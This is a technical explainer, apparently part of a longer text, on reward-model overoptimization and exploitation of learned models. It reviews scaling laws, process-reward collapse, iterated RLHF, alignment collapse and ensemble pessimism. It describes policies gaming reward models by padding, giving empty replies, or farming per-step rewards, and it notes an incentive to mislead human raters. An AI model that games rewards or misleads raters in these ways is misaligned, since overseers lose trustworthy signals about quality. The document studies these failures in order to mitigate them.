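Researchers usually measure this optimization by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. This is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under the trained policy than under the starting one. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a thousand tries, its KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergences of individual words add up, so a shift of 0.01 nats per word comes to 10 nats after a thousand words. Length therefore matters here too, but it adds to the distance from the starting policy rather than compounding errors.

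Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true quality as this distance grows. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized against the small models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

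| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b × d) | d(a − b × log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to 0 | a/b | exp(a/b) |

The top row is theirs, and the others follow from it by setting the slope, or the gain itself, to zero. a and b are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a is how much the policy initially gains per unit of distance, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

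Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which extended the distance from about 6 nats to 10. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near there.

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is also hard to locate in advance. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, but if b is really 0.3, it is at 106. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the same 25% error in b moves the peak only from 6 nats to 11. A developer who fits the reinforcement-learning curve to the early part of a run should therefore not rely on the fit to decide when to stop.

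Noise alone would not produce a peak. Among the ten routes with random errors, the optimizer picked one whose predicted return was too high, but its real return was no worse than the others'. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of each further point of score that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

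With equal variances, half of every extra point reflects a real improvement, so true quality keeps rising. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently far from the training data. This could happen, for example, if the reward model learned that longer answers are better and the policy now writes answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the coefficient *b* to such failures. They found that *b* shrank steadily as they made the reward model larger, while the coefficient *a* hardly changed under reinforcement learning.

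Surprisingly, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for policies that can.

KL divergence also can't be used to compare how far different methods have optimized. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. A limit of 10 nats that suits one method may be much too strict or too loose for the other. The two methods looked more alike when their results were plotted against the reward model's own score.

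Leaving out the separate reward model does not remove overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fit these results, about twice as well as a quadratic in KL did.

These curves don't tell a developer how much further a policy can go with more data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

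σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that would suit a given prompt.

The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A policy allowed to move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of exp(K) responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt. Once exp(K) exceeds 2pM, the comparisons provide no information for selecting more finely, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At p = 0.1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the useful KL limit from about 5 nats to 12, but increases the highest possible gain by only about 50%.

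Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. It used no human judges and trained no policy. To imitate reinforcement learning, they reweighted responses that a fixed policy had generated.

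The new law agrees with the old curves at small distances, where a best-of-n gain of roughly a × d is proportional to √KL. At large distances, the new law has a ceiling, while the old curves peak and then fall. The ideal reward model in Aouad and colleagues' proof can't be overoptimized, because its score for each response is the average true reward given the data, so a higher average score always means a higher average reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal when they extrapolate badly. A developer can use the new law to judge how much a larger dataset could help, but still has to measure where a particular reward model's peak lies.

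### When reward errors do add up over steps

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of giving one score to the whole response, so the policy has more to learn from. If training adds up the scores without discounting, an error of e per step can distort the total by e times the number of steps, and the policy decides how many steps to write. Suppose solving the problem scores 1 and a harmless but useless remark scores 0.1. Ten such remarks add up to the same score as solving the problem, and a hundred add up to ten times as much.

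In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether summing the scores of individual steps makes a reward model easier to exploit. They trained a process reward model on human labels for individual steps and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one version, each step's credit was the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. In the other, only the lowest score in the solution counted, so high scores on other steps could not make up for a mistake.

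With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved model reached 49.3%. Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems raised this to 53.3%, but training with the sum still collapsed at step 25 when the same check was added.

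One of the paper's examples shows how the collapse began. A solution opened with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of calculation with some mistakes. The reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. Summing the scores then made the thinking more likely and the calculation less likely, until the model only described how it would solve the problem. No single score had to be badly wrong for this to happen. Summing and taking the minimum differ in another way too, because the minimum keeps the rewards on a smaller scale, which also steadies training. But both versions used the same kind of step scores, so better scores can't explain the difference.

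Taking the minimum over step scores only delayed the exploitation. When the process reward model was the sole source of reward, the score rose sharply at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model rated these replies highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows. Under the minimum, each further step can only lower a solution's score, so the policy now had an incentive to write as little as possible instead of padding its solutions.

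In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked as correct. The collapse came only five updates after the first such answers. A developer relying on Gao and colleagues' smooth curves could therefore expect more warning than they will get.

Averaging the step scores limits how much padding can raise the reward, but doesn't eliminate the gain. One reward tested in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) is 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 if the reward model accepts the whole solution. A failed solution with four correct steps out of five gets 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Adding fifteen trivially correct steps raises the reward to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, though the answer is still wrong. The paper's best result came from using only the reward model's judgment of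 the whole solution, made after it had checked each step. This gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers.

Long agent tasks have the same weakness when each action earns its own reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a web agent, rewarded for each step, that learned to keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. If the reward is 0.1 for each field and 1 for submitting, which ends the task, then with γ = 0.99 an agent that never submits earns a discounted total of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 1 for submitting immediately.

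Rewarding steps only if the agent completes the task removes this incentive, but an untrained agent fails every time, so it gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping rewards for safe and well-formed actions throughout, rewarding progress only when a program confirms it from the state of the page, and making rewards for extras such as speed depend on finishing the task. The confirmed progress has to be something the agent can't repeat, or it will keep collecting that reward too.

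## Repairing the model with data from the policy that exploited it

Engineers can use error bounds and fitted curves to predict roughly when problems will arise, but neither corrects the model. The usual way to correct a dynamics model is to run the policy that exploited it, record what happens, and retrain the model on the new data. Developers do something similar with reward models when they collect new human judgments on the latest policy's outputs.

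### Running the policy to expose the error

In case A, the missing data were collisions with one wall. Suppose the engineer runs the trained policy in the real maze for 50 steps. The robot reaches the wall after one step and pushes against it for the other 49, so the log now holds 49 records of the robot pushing without moving. After retraining on these records, the model predicts a solid wall, and the shortcut no longer earns reward in imagined rollouts. The policy may then find a different error, and the engineer would run it in the real maze again.

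The same procedure does nothing in case B, because the reward model scores the real camera image just as it scored the imagined one. The mistake will not show up in the data until a person labels the image.

The repair for dynamics models got its standard form, and a proof, from Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. System identification is the control engineer's term for building a model of a system from observations in order to control it. Engineers were already collecting more data whenever a controller failed, and Ross and Bagnell turned this habit into an algorithm that repeats three steps:

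1. Train a policy in the current model.
2. Collect real transitions, half of them by running that policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's runs.
3. Fit a new model to all the transitions collected so far.

Their analysis shows how the repetition helps. For any policy, let c be the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the exploration data. The robot in case A spends 90% of its discounted time pushing against the wall. If such pushes make up 0.1% of the data, c is at least 900.

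Now compare the trained policy with any other policy. If the engineer collects data only once, the trained policy falls short of the other one by at most

planning error + ½(c_trained + c_other) × H × model error,

where H grows with the square of the effective horizon. The trouble is c_trained. Nobody knows the trained policy when the data are collected, and training pushes it towards places with little data, so this ratio can be huge. With the repeated procedure, the limit becomes

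planning error + c_other × H × model error.

The ratio for the trained policy no longer appears in the guarantee, because half of the data now come from the states that policy visits. The remaining ratio is small for any policy that the exploration data cover well. With enough rounds, the average model error approaches the lowest error achievable by any model of the chosen type on the pooled data. So either the procedure finds a good policy, or no model of that type fits the data, and the engineer can see the poor fit in the training error. The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last one.

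Exploration has to supply half of the data because the policy's own runs correct only the errors that make a route look better than it is. If the maze model wrongly puts a wall across the real 7-step route, the policy never goes there, so its runs never show that the route is open. Ross and Bagnell warn that a small share of exploration data isn't enough, since a model that can't fit all the data may fit the policy's data at the expense of the exploration data.

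The procedure was tested on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle a point with its nose facing inwards. With each of three sources of exploration data, it performed better than fitting the model once to a single batch from the same source. An older method that used an expert's data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled.

### More data from the old policy or from the new one

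Any extra data might improve a model, so justifying data collection with the exploiting policy requires a comparison with the same amount of data from another policy. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with WoVR, the system in which a classifier judges single frames from a video world model. Their base policy, trained on very few demonstrations, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The LIBERO simulator again stood in for reality, and the table gives the success rates measured there on two of its suites, each with ten tasks.

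| How the policy was trained | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training in a world model | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| World model from 1,500 base-policy runs | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| World model from 2,500 base-policy runs | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| World model from 1,500 base-policy runs, then 1,000 runs of the improved policy | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| As above, but every imagined rollout starts at the beginning of the task | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

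A thousand more runs of the base policy added 1.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for a thousand runs of the improved policy. Both versions used 2,500 runs in total, so the 5-point difference comes from which policy made the last thousand.

Jiang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. Every suite's result is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 trials per suite. In that case, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Luck in the trials is then unlikely to explain the 5-point difference, but it could explain the 1.7 points from extra base-policy data. Repeating the training might also give somewhat different policies, and the table has no measure of that variation.

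The training curves fit this explanation. The imagined success rate had kept rising while the real rate lagged behind, but the two were closer after this refresh of the world model. Since the imagined rate also depends on the classifier, the curves don't show how much of the original gap came from the world model.

WoVR also starts some imagined rollouts from a recorded moment shortly before the base policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp. The world model receives the first frame of the task and the last four frames before that moment, and predicts from there. If it had to generate everything leading up to the grasp, its errors could spoil the scene before the grasp began. Without these keyframe starts, the average fell from 82.5% to 79.7% (last row of the table). This effect is smaller than that of the refresh, and with 500 trials per suite it could be partly chance.

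One refresh was enough for these gains, so people supervised robots in only two sessions instead of throughout training. The final mix of 60% old-policy data and 40% new resembles Ross and Bagnell's even split, but WoVR has no guarantee like theirs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how far a policy trained in the world model may fall short of the best one.

Training a world model on the real runs also worked much better than training the policy on them directly. Across four LIBERO suites, direct reinforcement learning on 2,500 runs per suite raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%, while WoVR raised it to 69.5%.

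### Four rounds of new labels

The corresponding repair for reward models is iterated RLHF. After each round of training, people compare new responses from the latest policy, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, then train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round.

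The repair partly worked. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version of the procedure that Wolf and colleagues used. In every round, the two models' score distributions also drifted apart again whenever the policy moved far enough.

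One version separated the source of the labels from their number, as with the robot data. It trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The fourth round's reward model had no more data than the first, but its data came from a policy that had already been optimized. It did much better than the first at large distances, so new labels on the latest policy's outputs help here too.

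Training on the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A mixed sample from all rounds, limited to the size of a single round, was only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so the benefit of pooling seems to come mostly from having more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, did not match pooling the data when the reward models were small, but came closer with 160-million-parameter models.

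The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, a better reward model could not undo the damage from earlier rounds, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to repeated optimization having made the policy's outputs too uniform. When a policy always writes nearly the same answer, there are few differences for the new reward model to score.

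The gold model makes this repair look easier than it is in practice, because its scores count as the truth in the experiment and developers can query it as often as they like. If the policy has misled human raters, another round of their labels would confirm the error. The LIBERO simulator stands in for a real robot, but this substitution is milder, because a real robot would also log what happened to the bowl.

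Even with perfect labels, repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs returns the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, since a slightly higher score for one kind of answer can make the policy switch to it.

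### How correct labels can still lead a policy astray

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, go further and argue that retraining on the policy's own outputs can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, which they call alignment collapse. The following invented example illustrates how this could happen even when the labels are correct.

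Suppose a chatbot's answers differ only in their number of paragraphs, y. Their true quality is 10 − 2(y − 2)², which is highest at two paragraphs. The reward model can't represent this because it can only predict w × y for some number w. In each round, raters score the latest answers correctly, and developers refit w to those answers alone.

| Round | Length of answers | True quality, correctly labelled | Refitted w | Predicted quality with one more paragraph |
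|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

After every refit, the reward model scores the answers it just trained on exactly right. But w is still positive, so the model scores longer answers higher, and the policy lengthens them again. If the policy moves in small steps, it stops only when w reaches 0, at about 4.2 paragraphs, where the true quality is 0. The reward model is then stable in Wolf and colleagues' sense, because it correctly gives the current answers a score of 0 and refitting doesn't change it.

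A policy that took the next refit into account would behave differently. It would know that its answers will soon get their true score, so it would maximize 10 − 2(y − 2)² and stay at two paragraphs. Gauthier and colleagues express this in general terms. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, φ*(θ) the parameters after retraining on the policy's outputs, and J the score that the policy maximizes. The effect of a small change in the policy is then

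dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the steering term, measures how the change in the policy will alter the reward model and so the policy's future score. In the example, θ is the length and φ is w. At two paragraphs, the first term is 5, because the reward model predicts 5 more points for each added paragraph. The steering term is −5, because longer answers would lower w at the next refit. The two terms cancel, so the policy should stay at two paragraphs. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out the steering term, so it would make the answers longer.

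Computing the steering term exactly is too expensive for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues add an approximate correction to each response's score. When the reward model learns from direct ratings, the correction is proportional to

−(r − U) × g,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, and g measures how strongly training on this response would change its own score. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Since U is normally unknown, they also propose a version that looks at how the score changed when the reward model was last retrained. If retraining has just lowered the score of a response, the score was probably too high.

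The derivation assumes that the reward model retrains almost fully between policy updates and that its loss function is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single best fit. Neural networks usually don't satisfy the convexity condition, and it failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked during one of their small training runs. The correction, which takes less compute than the formula it approximates, still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports the approximation, but the theorem behind the formula doesn't strictly apply to such a network.

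Their small experiments also show when to expect a collapse. Ordinary retraining ended far from the best policy when the reward model had two 32-unit layers, but the problem largely disappeared with two 256-unit layers. Increasing the number of recent samples kept for retraining from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help the small model, but keeping every sample did, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that developers should pool all the comparisons. These results suggest trying a larger reward model and a complete dataset before a new training objective.

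Gauthier and colleagues then tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the reward model picked one, and both models trained on that choice. Another language model compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Version of the correction | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
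|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first row overstates what foresight can do, because this version used the source of the true preferences to choose among the eight candidates, and ordinary training did not. The second row is a fairer test, but its advantage is small (p = 0.029) and comes from a single training run. The "true preferences" were also artificial, since they came from a frozen copy of the language model that gave higher scores to text it could predict more easily. Only the last layer of the reward model could change, which limits its capacity and so makes collapse more likely. The comparison shows that the correction helped somewhat in this set-up, but not that ordinary training had made the model worse than it was at the start.

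The correction also depends on accurate labels. Suppose g is 1 and the reward model gives 8 points to a misleading answer whose true value is 5. If raters label the answer correctly, the correction is −3. If they also give it 8, the correction is 0. If the answer persuades them to give it 10, the correction becomes a bonus of 2. A policy that anticipates retraining on the judgments of people it can mislead therefore has an incentive to mislead them.

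### The same loop with a dynamics model

The example with the paragraphs also works for dynamics if y is a car's throttle setting and 10 − 2(y − 2)² is its speed, which drops above a setting of 2 because the wheels start to spin. A dynamics model that can only predict a speed of w × y, and is refitted each time to the latest run alone, produces the same table. The car ends up stationary with its wheels spinning, at a setting of about 4.2, even though the sensors reported every speed correctly.

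Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already described how policies and dynamics models are trained in almost the same way as Gauthier and colleagues describe iterated RLHF. One player chooses the policy that gets the most reward in the model, and the other chooses the model that best predicts what happens when the policy runs in the real environment. Their practical algorithms also leave out the steering term to save computation. In their experiments, learning could become unstable when both players made large changes at the same time, and it was slow when both took single small steps. They recommend that one player move slowly and the other adapt almost fully before each of those moves.

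At an equilibrium between the two players, the policy is nearly the best one in the model, and the model accurately predicts that policy's runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues also prove that the policy's real return can then fall short of the best possible return only because of the remaining planning error, the remaining model error, and the difference between where the best policy would really go and where the model predicts it would go. They treat that difference as an exploration problem.

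The stalled car shows why that term is needed. With w = 0, the model predicts a speed of 0 at every setting, so no policy looks better than the current one. The prediction is correct for the current setting, so the predicted and real returns agree. The car is therefore at an equilibrium, and the policy no longer exploits the model. The policy is still bad, because the model wrongly predicts a speed of 0 at a setting of 2, where the car would reach 10.

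This loop can arise with either kind of model when the model is too simple or forgets old data, but the two differ in how easily an engineer can get out of it. The log from the first run still shows a speed of 10 at a setting of 2. If the engineer pools all the runs, as Ross and Bagnell recommend, they will see that no straight line fits and can switch to a model that allows a curve. The same remedy works for the chatbot if the ratings are correct. But suppose raters are impressed by length and their scores rise steadily with every paragraph. A straight line then fits the pooled ratings very well, and because the training error is low, the developers have no reason to suspect a problem.

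### Repairing dynamics with human preferences

All the dynamics-model repairs described so far require new real runs, which may be too dangerous or expensive. *RENEW* replaces those runs with human preferences, the kind of data that normally trains a reward model. People compare two imagined transitions and choose the more physically realistic one. They can do this without knowing how to drive the robot, for example by noticing that it passes through a wall.

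The training formula is the one for reward models, with one substitution. Where a reward model would supply a score for each sequence, *RENEW* uses the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model gives to the sequence. For a single transition, the predicted chance that a person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is therefore

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the dynamics model's probabilities for the two outcomes. Suppose the maze model gives a robot that pushes against the wall a 10% chance of staying in front of it and a 90% chance of coming out behind it. The formula then predicts that people will prefer the first outcome only 10% of the time. When they choose it every time, training raises the first probability and lowers the second.

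Whether the repair works depends on the question people answer. *RENEW* illustrates this with a maze in which one imagined robot takes 7 steps to the goal and another takes 3 by clipping through a wall. If people are asked which robot did better at the task, many will choose the faster one. That answer is reasonable as a judgment about rewards, since arriving sooner is better. But the formula would treat it as evidence about physics, and training would make the model even more certain that robots can pass through the wall. Asking which route is more realistic avoids this. A developer who reused existing RLHF data to repair a world model would make the same mistake, because those labels usually record which outcome people wanted.

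Learning dynamics from scratch takes far more preference labels than observed transitions. On three of four small puzzles and games, models trained on a million preference labels had similar errors to models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. On the fourth, a sliding-tile puzzle, the preference-trained model did much better. Roughly a thousand labels were therefore needed to match one transition. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while seeing which of 100 cells a robot moved to can give up to 6.6 bits, which explains a factor of about seven. Much of the rest probably arises because many comparisons involve transitions the model already predicts well, so they improve it little.

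*RENEW* therefore concentrates the questions where they are likely to matter. It trains an ensemble of three dynamics models and asks more often about states in which their predictions disagree. In one test, the models had first trained on 500 transitions each and then received 1,600 labels:

| Maze size | Before repair | Labels spread evenly | Labels targeted by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
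| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The figures are the share of transitions the model predicted correctly. Targeting helped in every maze, but only a little in the larger two. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the original model worse, while targeted ones improved it. In two simple tasks with continuous states, swinging up a two-part pendulum and driving a car up a hill, evenly spread labels gave lower error than targeted ones when the model used the number of candidate outcomes that had worked best in the puzzles. The researchers suggest that disagreement within the ensemble is a less reliable sign of error when states are continuous.

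None of these tests included training a policy in the repaired model to see whether it could still exploit errors, and high accuracy alone doesn't rule that out. If all three models make the same mistake and leave a gap in a wall, their disagreement may not reveal it, but the behavior of a policy that exploits the gap would. Developers could combine the two ideas by asking people about the transitions the latest policy relies on.

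The labels also came from a program, not from people. The program had access to the true next state and always chose whichever of the two predictions was closer to it. Anyone with such a program could record the true transitions instead, and the researchers describe the experiment as a diluted form of supervised learning. The experiment shows that 1,600 correct labels can repair a small maze model, but it does not measure how many of those labels people would get right.

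At five seconds per label, 1,600 labels would take a little over two hours and a million would take almost 1,400 hours. If the robot can safely drive into the wall, a single run takes much less time. Preference labels make more sense for situations that nobody wants to repeat, such as near-crashes on a road, and for errors that people can easily see, such as a robot passing through a wall. But they also bring the judgment gap into dynamics, where sensor logs had avoided it. For example, few people could tell from a clip whether a gripper would have held on to a wet glass.

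## Limiting optimization with uncertainty estimates, short rollouts and penalties

New real runs and human labels take time to collect, and until they arrive, the policy trains against a model that still has errors. Engineers can reduce the harm from these errors by restricting the optimizer. They have few other options when they can't collect new data, as in a hospital that can't try new treatments on its patients.

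### Penalizing uncertain transitions

Uncertainty estimates usually come from an ensemble. An engineer trains, say, five dynamics models on the same log but starts each from different random weights. The models make similar predictions where the log contains many examples. Where it contains few, their predictions depend more on the starting weights and tend to differ, so disagreement is a sign of sparse data.

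Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built a penalty on such estimates for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recordings without any new real runs. Their policy trains inside the dynamics model on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalized return can't exceed the real one. Training then raises a guaranteed minimum.

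In case A, no state in the maze is worth more than 1, so the theory gives λ = γ × 1 = 0.9. A perfect estimate would give u = 1 at the phantom shortcut, which the robot reaches on its second step. The penalized return is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is what the shortcut really earns. The model is right about the 7-step route, so its return stays at 0.53 and the policy takes that route.

No known estimate of the model's error is perfect. Yu and colleagues used the largest spread that any ensemble member predicted for its own output, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several estimates with the true dynamics error on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and the ensemble's variance tracked that error most closely.

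The penalty worked well on tasks that the recordings didn't cover. In one, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from data that only showed it running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809. MOPO reached 4,017, and the same method without the penalty reached 2,971. But on a Hopper dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where an expert gets about 100. The same method scored 56 without the penalty, and copying the recorded actions scored 112.

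*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard limit instead. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the ensemble's predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves permanently to an extra state, HALT, with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. HALT prevents this, which makes sense when a single mistake could break a robot. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cuts off unreliable rollouts, but without the large negative reward.

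According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. Neither would help in case B, because all five dynamics models correctly predict the route to the polished panel. Since they agree, the penalty is 0 and the reflected marker still earns 0.81.

### Pessimism about rewards

To deal with case B, the ensemble has to consist of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. These invented scores show how they differ:

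| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strange answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

A policy that maximizes the mean will write the strange answer because one faulty model likes it. The other two rules prevent this.

In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, the reward models had 44 million parameters each and differed only in their random seeds. The training labels came from a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and in one version the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, which neither of the two pessimistic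 rules produced.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, and the policy performed considerably worse.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

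r̃ = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). This approximation can be poor because the variance penalizes a very high score as severely as a very low one. At β = 1, for example, the full formula gives 1.2, while the approximation gives −2.5.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would be too similar, so they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. For each task and model size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time.

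This extra variety helped. When the largest reward models selected summaries, a still larger reward model scored a single model's choice above the starting policy's summary in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

But even with the more varied ensembles, training still produced several unwanted patterns. Lists rose from about 8% of the chatbot answers in the human data, where raters had neither favoured nor avoided them, to roughly half of the answers after training. Summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Their explanation is that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement among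 ensemble members is therefore an unreliable sign even of missing data.

### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose J judges have errors of variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

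expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five judges each have an error variance of σ² = 1 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance of the average rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. Judged by disagreement, the ensemble looks ten times more certain, even though its average is much less accurate.

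No method of combining the scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five judges give an answer 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and overrated by 3 by every judge. The scores are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can tell the two cases apart.

Real judges are highly correlated. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

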